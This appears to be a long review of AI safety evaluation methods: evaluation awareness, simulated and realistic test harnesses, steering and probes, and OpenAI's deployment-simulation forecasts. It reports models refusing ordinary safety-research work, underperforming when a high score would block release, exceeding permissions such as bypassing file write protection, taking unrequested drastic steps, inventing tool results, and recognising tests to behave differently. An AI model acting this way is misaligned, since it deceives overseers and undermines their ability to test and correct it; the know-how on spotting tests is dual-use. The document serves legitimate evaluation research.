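Evaluators often test a model through its API, an interface that lets a program send questions to the model directly. Most people use a website or an app instead, where the company may add its own instructions, web search and safeguards. Testing the same model through the API and through the app can therefore mean testing different products.

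In November 2026, NPR reported on a test of chatbots' answers to questions about elections. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The testers replied that they got comparable results on the web. If so, the interface probably wasn't the main cause of the errors, although it did make the test differ from ordinary use. Anthropic's explanation was reasonable, and asking the same questions on the website was the right way to check it.

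*Challenges of Auditing* (2026) describes a more systematic comparison using 50 questions that patients had asked on a medical website. The researchers put each question to GPT-5.3 through the developer interface, the ordinary ChatGPT app and ChatGPT Health, a version for medical questions. They also put each one to GPT-5.4 through the developer interface and ChatGPT, with web search turned on for both. They asked each question three times by each route because a model can give different answers to the same question, and a difference between two routes means little unless it is larger than the variation within each.

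Every session in that study started without memory, earlier conversation or personal data. This makes the comparison between routes fairer, but it leaves out information that the app may have about a regular user. An evaluator who wants to know what a regular user will see also has to test with that information included.

### What convenient tests are good for

Convenient tests have a smaller cost advantage over trials in real settings than their supporters suggest. In a note for METR (2026), a researcher who helped run the laboratory trial put its cost at $1.9 million and estimated that two written biology benchmarks cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Supporters also say that convenient tests are easy to repeat and good for ranking models. Evaluators can reuse a benchmark on new models, but many benchmarks stop being informative within months because models soon beat the experts.

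A bigger advantage of capability scores is that they take less time. The trial took a team of four more than a year, and companies released four leading models while it was running. A company typically has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so it can't run a trial like this before each release.

Convenient tests detected large improvements between models but were much worse at separating models with similar scores. Test scores and maintainers' merge rates both rose considerably from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's maintainers reviewed similar numbers of changes that had passed the tests from Claude Opus 4 (60), GPT-5 (61) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (63), but they found substantially more problems with the quality of GPT-5's code.

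In the medical study, Command R+ ranked last of the three models at naming relevant conditions when working alone, but first in conversations with people. The margins of error were about six points, so the ranking in conversations could be due to chance. GPT-4o was the best at choosing an action by itself, but the people who used it did no better than the control group. A company that wanted to know which model would help patients most would have learned little from the models' solo scores. Three models in one study and five in the other are too few to show how often rankings from tests fail to hold in real settings.

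Convenient tests used to be good for ruling out danger. If a model answered written questions about laboratory work less well than an expert, it was unlikely to be much help to a novice in a real laboratory, provided that the low score wasn't caused by a faulty benchmark or a missing tool. Most biology benchmarks can no longer be used this way because models now outscore the experts. But a high score doesn't establish that the danger is real, as the laboratory trial showed.

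The METR researcher proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using them to interpret the benchmark scores of models released in between. This would suit models that a company runs on its own servers, because the company could strengthen the safeguards if a later trial revealed a problem. It would not suit a model that anyone can download, since the company could not take it back. The approach also relies on the same kind of assumption as reweighting, in this case that the relationship between scores and real performance stays roughly the same from one trial to the next. New models could change that relationship, and so could users who have become better at working with AI.

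## Experiments that vary how realistic a safety test looks

Unlike ordinary software, a language model can notice that it is being tested and change its behavior in response. Its instructions, its user's messages and the output of its commands can reveal that a situation is staged. If the model then behaves better than it would after release, the result is a false pass.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, covers three things that need separate evidence. A model may be able to tell a test from real use when asked. It may say, unprompted, that it might be in a test, either in its answer or in its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). It may also behave differently because it suspects a test. Only a change in behaviour makes a test misleading, but the first two are much easier to measure.

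### How artificial current tests are

Most safety tests for agents look little like the settings where people use agents. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks. They classed 34 as sandboxed, meaning the agent uses a limited set of tools in an isolated setting. Four others ran real tools in containers, one used live websites, and one had a language model simulate the tools' replies. The review found no benchmark whose results anyone had checked against records of incidents in deployment. All six benchmarks that tested agents' own tendencies, such as scheming or resisting shutdown, were sandboxed. Models that recognise they are being tested are a particular problem for these benchmarks.

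Li and colleagues argue that less realistic tests make agents look safer. They point out that a containerised benchmark found unsafe behaviour in 50% to 86% of its risky tasks, compared with a failure rate of 23.9% in the older benchmark with made-up replies. This comparison is weak evidence about realism because 23.9% was the rate for the safest agent in the older study. A more informative result comes from one of the scheming benchmarks, where removing a single tool cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%. Small details of a test environment can evidently have a large effect, although this result doesn't show which version was closer to real use.

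The review also ran twelve models on four benchmarks and found no agreement between the rankings. GPT-5.4 was among the safest at refusing harmful requests but among the most vulnerable to instructions hidden in the data it read, while Grok 4.20 was the opposite. A good score on one safety benchmark therefore supports only a narrow claim. The disagreement isn't an environment mismatch, though, because these are different risks.

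### Cues in the task and cues in the environment

A model might recognise a test from the task or from its surroundings. A request to retrain the model's own successor could arouse suspicion even on a real company's network, and an everyday request could do so if a command's output looked invented. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tried to separate these two cues.

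The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, started with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model (the auditor) tests another (the target). The auditor receives a description of a scenario, plays the user, and makes up the result of every command the target runs. The auditor often supplied suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake results, so the institute built a more realistic harness, with instructions and tools modelled on those of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

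They then collected transcripts of the institute's own staff using Claude Code. A language model summarised each transcript as a task, and the auditor simulated the same tasks in the new harness. Because the tasks matched, any difference between the real and simulated transcripts had to come mostly from the environment. A further set of simulations gave the target opportunities to sabotage research on AI safety, which added cues from the task.

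When the researchers showed Claude models a real and a simulated transcript of ordinary work, most did worse than chance at picking out the simulation. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. The models were much better at recognising the sabotage scenarios, and often gave the unusually high stakes as a reason. The harness had therefore removed most of the cues in the environment but not those in the task. The comparison was imperfect because all the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulations of itself.

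In the sabotage scenarios, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without a chain of thought and 17.1% with one. The rates for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5% and 36.3%. These counts include passing remarks, after which the model often carried on as if the situation were real. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't read its chain of thought.

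The study found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested. An automated grader flagged a few cases, but every one that people reviewed was a false alarm. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, and the institute's staff twice met similar refusals in their own work. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 declined to format some text because the text described the test scenarios. These two anecdotes are limited evidence from outside the test that the refusals are real, and the study has no comparable evidence about sabotage.

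### Making a simulation more convincing

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried two ways of making Petri's tests harder to recognise. In critique refinement, the target model helps to improve its own test:

1. The auditor drafts its next action, such as a message from the user or the output of a command.
2. A separate copy of the target reads the conversation and explains how to make the draft look less like a test.
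3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use.

In the main experiment, the auditor started with four drafts at every turn and took each through two revisions. Copies of the target then chose between the four revised drafts in a knockout, and the test continued with the winner.

The second technique, DISH, replaces the imitation harness with a real one. The target runs inside Claude Code or a similar product from its own developer, and the researchers intercept the traffic between the product and the model. The target therefore receives the product's real instructions and tool descriptions, but the auditor still simulates the results of its tool calls.

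To measure realism, the researchers showed a copy of the target one transcript of a test and one of real use, and asked it which was more realistic. The realism win rate is how often the copy chose the test. If the copy couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%.

| Target model | General scenarios: ordinary Petri | With critique refinement | Coding scenarios: ordinary Petri | With a real harness |
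|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

The improvements are large relative to the starting points, but Sonnet 4.6 still identified the test 74% of the time and Opus 4.8 93% of the time. Only the Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gains from the real harness were too large to attribute to chance. Combining both techniques gave the best result for every model in the coding scenarios, although GPT-5.5's win rate was still only 9%.

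Some of this gap exists because many scenarios involved dramatic events that rarely occur in ordinary use. The researchers therefore gave the auditor the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions and compared each simulation with the original. Even then, neither technique raised the win rate to 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8.

That is much worse than the near-chance detection Souly and colleagues reported for ordinary tasks. The newer models may be better at spotting a simulation, but the two studies also used different transcripts and questions. In another of the experiments, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 judged ordinary Petri tests more realistic than real conversations 66% of the time. A win rate therefore depends on the model as well as the test, so evaluators have to measure it again for each new model.

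### Side effects of a more realistic test

Critique refinement made tests drift from their purpose, because the events a tester wants to stage are often the ones that look suspicious. The researchers scored how closely each test followed its original instructions on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.5, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73, while the other models' scores fell less. GPT-5.5's advice to the auditor caused the drop, as only about 9% of its critiques took the test's purpose into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's. Realism also improved among tests that stayed close to their instructions, so drift doesn't explain all of the improvement.

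Making the tests more realistic also changed the kinds of misbehaviour that appeared. Ratings of concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. The revised tests were longer, more gradual and less blunt. In the original versions, a user might announce a harmful plan, and Sonnet 4.6 would refuse. When the same harm was part of routine work for a plausible employer, Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with it, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done things it hadn't.

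GPT-5.5 scored badly in the original tests partly because it took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing. In those tests, it usually received a blunt order to stand down and had nobody else to contact. The realistic versions usually included someone it could tell, and it raised the matter with them instead.

These changes make it hard to attribute a difference in behaviour to evaluation awareness. A user who builds trust over twenty messages is more realistic than one who immediately asks for something terrible, but also puts a different kind of pressure on the model. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite another study that also changed two things together. It used realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave, and measured sabotage by Gemini agents fell almost to zero. Realistic tests can find more or less misbehaviour than artificial ones, so adding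 a fixed allowance to an artificial test's score can't correct it.

Making a test more realistic also takes more computing. The researchers used a similar amount of computing on longer ordinary tests, with 235 turns instead of 30 and several attempts at each scenario. For the three models they compared, the worst attempt revealed more concerning behaviour than the realistic test did, but it was far less realistic. The longer search was the better use of computing for someone looking for as many failures as possible.

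### Growing a test from a real session

Tests can also avoid an artificial setting by starting from real conversations. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 public transcripts of people working with a coding agent and cut each off partway through. An auditor then continued the conversation for up to three exchanges, steering it towards a situation that might lead the agent to exceed its instructions. In one such situation, the agent's password fails, but a colleague's working password is in a nearby file.

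A judge model compared these transcripts with other real sessions. It chose the continued sessions 42% of the time and the sessions they came from 43% of the time, so the added turns barely reduced their realism. It chose tests that an auditor built from scratch 29% of the time. The comparison used only ten of the sessions. It also used one judge model instead of asking each target, so these rates aren't comparable with those of Ahlqvist and colleagues.

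A scan of 900 tests of three models found five responses that raised the possibility of a test and none that asserted it. The same scan flagged one of the 100 real sessions. The tests still showed clear differences in behaviour. For example, Kimi K3 kept getting around a file's write protection after a written rule forbade it, whereas GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped.

This method suits everyday lapses, such as editing a file when the user has only asked a question. It works less well for scenarios in which an agent could copy itself out of a laboratory, because an ordinary session would not reach that point in three exchanges. Even in Lim and Neo's tests, three of the five responses that raised the possibility of a test came from the locked-file scenario, where the lock sometimes looked like part of a test.

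### What models mention and what they detect

Many safety reports count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. A low count is weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed the test. GPT-5.5 rarely mentioned tests in the experiments by Ahlqvist and colleagues, yet it picked out the ordinary Petri test about 99% of the time when asked. The model may not have considered the question until it was asked, so how often it noticed the test unprompted could lie anywhere between those two rates.

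Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built a probe, a simple formula that reads these activations. They based it on pairs of prompts that differed mainly in whether they described a real user or an evaluator. Given a random benchmark question and a random real conversation, the probe at its best layer in each of six open models would correctly identify the benchmark question more than 70% of the time. Part of this may reflect differences in topic and style between benchmarks and ordinary chats.

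The models seldom put any such distinction into words, and between 93.9% and 99.8% of their responses contained no sign of evaluation awareness. The probe's ratings of how test-like a prompt was did not reliably predict whether a model would mention a test. For most models, a random formula predicted this about as well. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from six measures that were barely correlated.

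Chains of thought may also become less useful for detecting whether a model is aware of being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the test report published with it, ranks the model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling the content of their reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

A high count of remarks about testing is easier to interpret. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one of Anthropic's models because the model mentioned testing so often. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of a test of Claude Haiku 4.5 that used scenarios of blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Anthropic explained, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that the model had shown clear awareness of being tested in all three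 scenarios, and that it did not trust the results to represent how the model would behave in real emergencies. The test used many variants of the same three stories, so a model that recognised one variant would probably recognise the rest.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

The best-known evidence that a model's behavior can depend on whether it thinks it is being tested comes from OpenAI's o3. In a 2025 study of training against scheming, Schoen and colleagues found that o3 sometimes remarked that a scenario looked like a test of alignment, and that this reasoning affected how often it misbehaved. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, traces where these remarks came from. Their frequency in alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% during a stage of training meant only to improve o3's abilities, although that stage included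 no alignment tests.

The post covers a wider category, metagaming, which is reasoning about grading, rewards or oversight outside the scenario's story. Metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour. In one scenario, o3 was told that a high score would block its release, which gave it a reason to underperform deliberately. From the end of capability training to the released model, metagaming in this scenario rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of responses, and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a scenario about falsifying records, metagaming and misbehaviour both fell sharply. OpenAI couldn't determine whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped writing down its reasoning about grading.

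A model that recognises a test can also misjudge what the tester wants. If it concludes that the test rewards following every instruction when the right response is to refuse, its awareness would cause a false fail. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues on similar grounds that evaluators should report what kind of test a model thinks it is in, because different kinds affect behaviour differently.

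A dispute over GPT-6 Astra shows that a single test result can be hard to interpret. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the scenario was contrived. The testers had planted a second hidden piece of data in the software around the exercise, and Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of its attempts.

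The objection weakens the result but doesn't overturn it. Astra also stayed within bounds in the attempts where it wrote nothing about grading, though it could have recognised those as tests too. A model that thinks about grading can also have other reasons to behave well. To settle the question, OpenAI would need a version of the test that Astra couldn't distinguish from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

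### Suppressing awareness inside the model

Companies have tried to avoid the problem by changing the model instead of the test. In steering, researchers find a pattern of activations associated with being in a test and weaken it while the model runs. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes how Anthropic used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which made the model mention tests less often. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic extended the method to automated audits, scenarios of agents acting against their employers, and tests of deception, sycophancy and biological knowledge.

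The results have varied between models. The web page *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's finding that suppression made Claude Mythos Preview more willing to cooperate with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Suppression increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, than in earlier models. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests much more often than its predecessors, and that tests could largely be distinguished from real use by its activations. However, Anthropic said this awareness had "shown only modest behavioral effects".

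Steering might also exaggerate these effects, because weakening a pattern linked to tests could weaken the tendency to refuse too, even if awareness doesn't influence refusal. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) examined this in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They identified the 5,000 neurons (individual units of the network) whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences, and held each at its usual level.

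This almost eliminated remarks about testing, and the model also refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals fell even in responses that would not have mentioned a test, and the remarks explained only 4% to 10% of the drop. Many of the neurons also pushed the model directly towards refusing. When the researchers left that part of the neurons' output unchanged, about half of the lost refusals returned, while remarks about testing stayed rare.

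If the same is true of larger models, part of the extra cooperation with misuse in Mythos Preview could be a side effect of the method. That explanation would fit the extra deception in Opus 4.7 less well, since deceiving someone is not simply a failure to refuse. Feng and colleagues' evidence on refusal comes from one fairly small model, which is reason to run the same check on the larger models but not enough to correct their results.

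Telling a model that it isn't in a test takes less work than steering, and is sometimes more effective. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to produce a particular marker in response to evaluation cues. A line in its instructions stating that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker, but a line stating that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect. The paper suggests that evaluation and deployment aren't opposites, since a company can evaluate a model after deploying it. A more capable model might not believe either statement.

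### Realism or stress tests

Some evaluators treat realism as the main goal, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may not behave well after release. Ahlqvist and colleagues consider realism especially important for anyone worried that models may game their tests. They note that current models rarely appear to do this, which for now favours searching longer for failures over making simulations more convincing.

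The argument for artificial stress tests is that some situations can't look ordinary. Souly and colleagues point out that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. A request to oversee the training of a more powerful model will look unusual however good the harness is, and if researchers waited for a natural example, the danger would already be present. Stress tests can also make a vague worry specific enough to fix. In a follow-up to its 2025 study of blackmail, espionage and murder scenarios, Anthropic argues that once researchers can point to an agent altering records or hiding a change to code, developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. It also reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, though results would improve in the same way if a model had come to recognise those scenarios.

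The two sides are partly talking about different test results. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model would do something dangerous in a real crisis. A safe model passes a stress test 98% of the time, but a dangerous one passes 80% of the time because it often recognises the test. By Bayes' rule, a pass lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to about 8%, while a failure raises it to about 53%. If the test were convincing enough that a dangerous model passed only 20% of the time, a pass would lower the probability to about 2%. Stress tests are therefore useful mainly when a model fails them, and making them more realistic helps mainly by turning a pass into stronger evidence of safety.

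Even a failure is informative only if safe models seldom fail. If a contrived story led 20% of safe models to misbehave, perhaps because they treated it as fiction or as an exercise in obedience, a failure in this example would leave the probability at 10%. Evaluators can change one suspicious detail at a time and check whether the misbehaviour persists. A failure that persists through several changes deserves more weight than one that depends on a single odd instruction.

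Souly and colleagues also argue that a task that makes a model suspicious need not invalidate a test, provided that the model would meet the same tasks after release, because it would be suspicious there too. This is a good argument when the tasks really are the same, but it implies that a model could also mistake a real emergency for a test. The model might then behave well because it expects to be graded, or act recklessly because it thinks nothing is at stake. Models have already mistaken real systems for simulated ones, so evaluators need to test what a model does when it wrongly thinks a situation is staged, as well as when it thinks the situation is real.

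## Forecasts of released behaviour checked against what happened

Developers can measure the gap between a safety test and real use by forecasting how often a new model will misbehave, then counting how often it does after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this for OpenAI's GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their method usually predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become much more or less common. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming no change, and one was wrong by a factor of 21.

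### How deployment simulation works

The method reuses real conversations with the previous model, in five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in software that imitates the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
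4. A grader, which is another AI model with fixed instructions, labels the replies. The share it flags for each kind of misbehaviour becomes the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader labels real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Because the sample is random, each kind of request appears in it about as often as in real use. The forecast needs no reweighting if the new model's users ask for much the same things as the old model's did.

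The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the others deceptive or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's use.

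The researchers score a forecast by dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller. This multiplicative error is 1 for a perfect forecast and 2 for a forecast that is double or half the observed rate. To avoid dividing by zero, they calculate the rate for K cases in N replies as (K + ½)/(N + 1).

### Successes and failures

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two alternatives. One was OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts test, which uses real conversations that earlier models handled badly. The other was to assume that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

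In the disallowed-content categories that both tests cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one release and the next. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%) and Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). Three of the six changes that Challenging Prompts missed were in extremism, where its prompts drew no violations from any model and so gave no prediction. Without extremism, the simulation predicted 9 of 10 changes and Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Across all the tracked categories, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of changes this large.

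The forecasts of exact rates were less consistent. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 for the series. Forecast and observed rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is less impressive than it sounds. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so assuming no change would probably produce a high correlation too. Six of the GPT-5.4 categories show the range of results, in cases per 100,000 replies:

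| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
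| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The formal comparison used a different score. For a forecast p and K cases in N replies, it is −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N, which is lower when the forecast makes the observed count more probable. The simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories but a slightly worse average. Large errors on common behaviours affect the average most, so one or two categories can decide the comparison. The simulation would have had the better average without the fabricated facts in the fifth row, and a deficit about two and a half times as large without the tool results in the first row.

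Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation forecast better than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. A good forecast matters most in those categories, but nobody knows in advance which they will be, and assuming no change is bound to do badly in them. The simulation did better in only three of the nine steadier categories, so it is more useful for warning of large changes than for estimating a stable rate.

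Only the GPT-5.4 results were unknown when the researchers made their predictions, and even the GPT-5.4 predictions went through several versions. Each p-value below is the probability of seeing an advantage at least as large as the observed one if the simulation were no better than the alternative.

| Version of the GPT-5.4 analysis | Simulation against no change | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
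|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with two errors corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April version used a more realistic simulation. The final version corrected two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation, in the figures for the alternatives. Williams and colleagues say that even the final result against Challenging Prompts does not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they filed before release did not clearly beat either alternative.

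### The calculator-hacking miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The habit first appeared in GPT-5.1, and in GPT-5.2 it occurred in 11 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast a large drop for GPT-5.4, to 1.7 per 100,000, but the actual rate more than tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

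A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the live product or because the new model's conversations differ from the old model's. To separate these causes, the researchers also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. If F is the original forecast, S the rate in this second simulation and P the real rate, then

P/F = (P/S) × (S/F).

The first factor, P/S, is the environment-fidelity error. P and S use the same model, source of conversations and grader, so apart from chance only the environment differs. The second factor, S/F, is the conversation-mix error, because both rates come from the simulation and only the conversations change. The two errors can offset each other. If the simulation halves a rate and the change in conversations doubles it, the forecast will be right by luck.

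The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The error for calculator hacking was a factor of 20.7, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 20.7/2.5, or about 8. Unlike the experiments on coding agents, this comparison changed only the environment, and that change was enough to hide more than four-fifths of the cases of one behaviour.

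Williams and colleagues suspect that the largest misses came mainly from generating replies with different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. If so, those misses were due to an engineering problem rather than a basic limit on forecasting.

The same analysis partly addresses the objection that the method simulates only one reply, whereas in a real conversation the model's earlier replies influence what the user asks next. Conversations from GPT-5.4's release, unlike those from GPT-5.2's release, contain GPT-5.4's earlier replies and users' reactions to them, so the conversation-mix error includes this effect. That error never exceeded about 2.5. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

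Rates also changed from week to week under the same model, often by more than they changed between releases. Some of that variation may come from updates to the model's standing instructions. The researchers sampled conversations from a long period and now think using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

A developer can estimate the environment's effect before release by simulating the old model and comparing the result with its real behaviour. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000, about two-thirds of the real rate of 56.0. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast in proportion gives 54.4 instead of 36.5, closer to the observed 63.4. But this correction assumes that the environment distorts both models' behaviour equally. Across the nine disallowed-content categories with the necessary figures, it would have improved four forecasts, worsened four and left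 one about the same.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) makes a similar assumption. It predicts relative changes by comparing simulations of the new and old models. By then the simulation had become more faithful, with a median environment error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

### Whether the simulation looks like a test

Using real conversations also avoids much of the work of making an invented scenario convincing. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own behaviour and asked it to sort tests from real use. It correctly labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of ordinary tests, which included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scheming scenarios. It mistook 5.38% of the real conversations for tests, often because a user was trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. It labelled 5.1% of the simulated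 conversations as tests.

GPT-5.2 also reasoned about grading or oversight in 0.12% of real conversations, compared with 0.84% to 76% of transcripts across the groups of ordinary tests. The simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones on all three measures the researchers used.

A close match was likely because everything before the final reply was a real conversation. The model sorting the transcripts relied largely on obvious format features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The comparison also used GPT-5.2's own conversations, whereas a new model would read replies its predecessor wrote and might notice that they were not in its own style.

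### Replaying agents' sessions

Coding agents are harder to simulate because their commands read and change things outside the conversation. A single session can contain hundreds of commands, and nobody can fully reconstruct every service the agent used. But giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model invent the results of the agent's commands. They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent, and gave the simulating model four aids:

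- the record of the original session, so that an identical command could return an identical result, including any failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands
- a database of commands and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

They then showed a judge model the real and simulated endings of a session and asked which was real. The judge chose the simulation 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5%, close to chance, with all of them. When they simulated GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the simulated rates of misbehaviour were also similar to the real ones.

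The record of the original session helps least when the new model does something its predecessor did not, which is when new misbehaviour is most likely to appear. The simulated sessions were also less realistic for later models. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, they won 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI has used these simulations in several system cards. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) described the simulation of chats as experimental and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. It reported that, as coding agents, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 each misbehaved severely in 0.01% of cases.

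In July, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5. A reasonable user would not expect such actions and would strongly object to them, as with deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI reports, without giving exact rates, that its monitoring of internal use found increases similar in size to those it forecast. This is some evidence that the method can work for agents. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier chat forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation. A developer that keeps improving its method needs to keep the old version running long enough to test its predictions.

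In September, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks in simulation with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, a 53% drop that is too large to attribute to chance. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. In tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The awareness visible in Astra's reasoning therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though awareness that didn't appear there still could.

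### Failures that old conversations don't reveal

If a failure occurs once in q replies on average, the chance that a sample of n replies contains no example is about e^(−n/q). For a failure that occurs once in ten million replies, a sample of one million will contain no example about 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the researchers would need about 30 million replies. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

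The audit can reliably find new kinds of misbehaviour only if they are more common than that. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind at a rate above about 1 in 35,000. At that rate, their 700,000 real conversations would contain about 20 cases on average, and fewer than 10 only about 0.5% of the time. The audit of real conversations found no new kind, as predicted. Concluding from this that the prediction was right assumes that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is one retrospective success, in which an audit of simulated GPT-5.1 conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before release.

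Testers can find rarer failures by sampling risky conversations more often and then adjusting the estimated failure rate to account for this. Suppose that the one-in-ten-million failure occurs only in 1% of conversations, and that testers can identify that 1%. A million replies to those conversations would contain about ten failures, and dividing the resulting rate by 100 would give the rate for all conversations. Identifying the risky conversations is the difficult part. OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating, but testers would still miss any failure outside the selected conversations.

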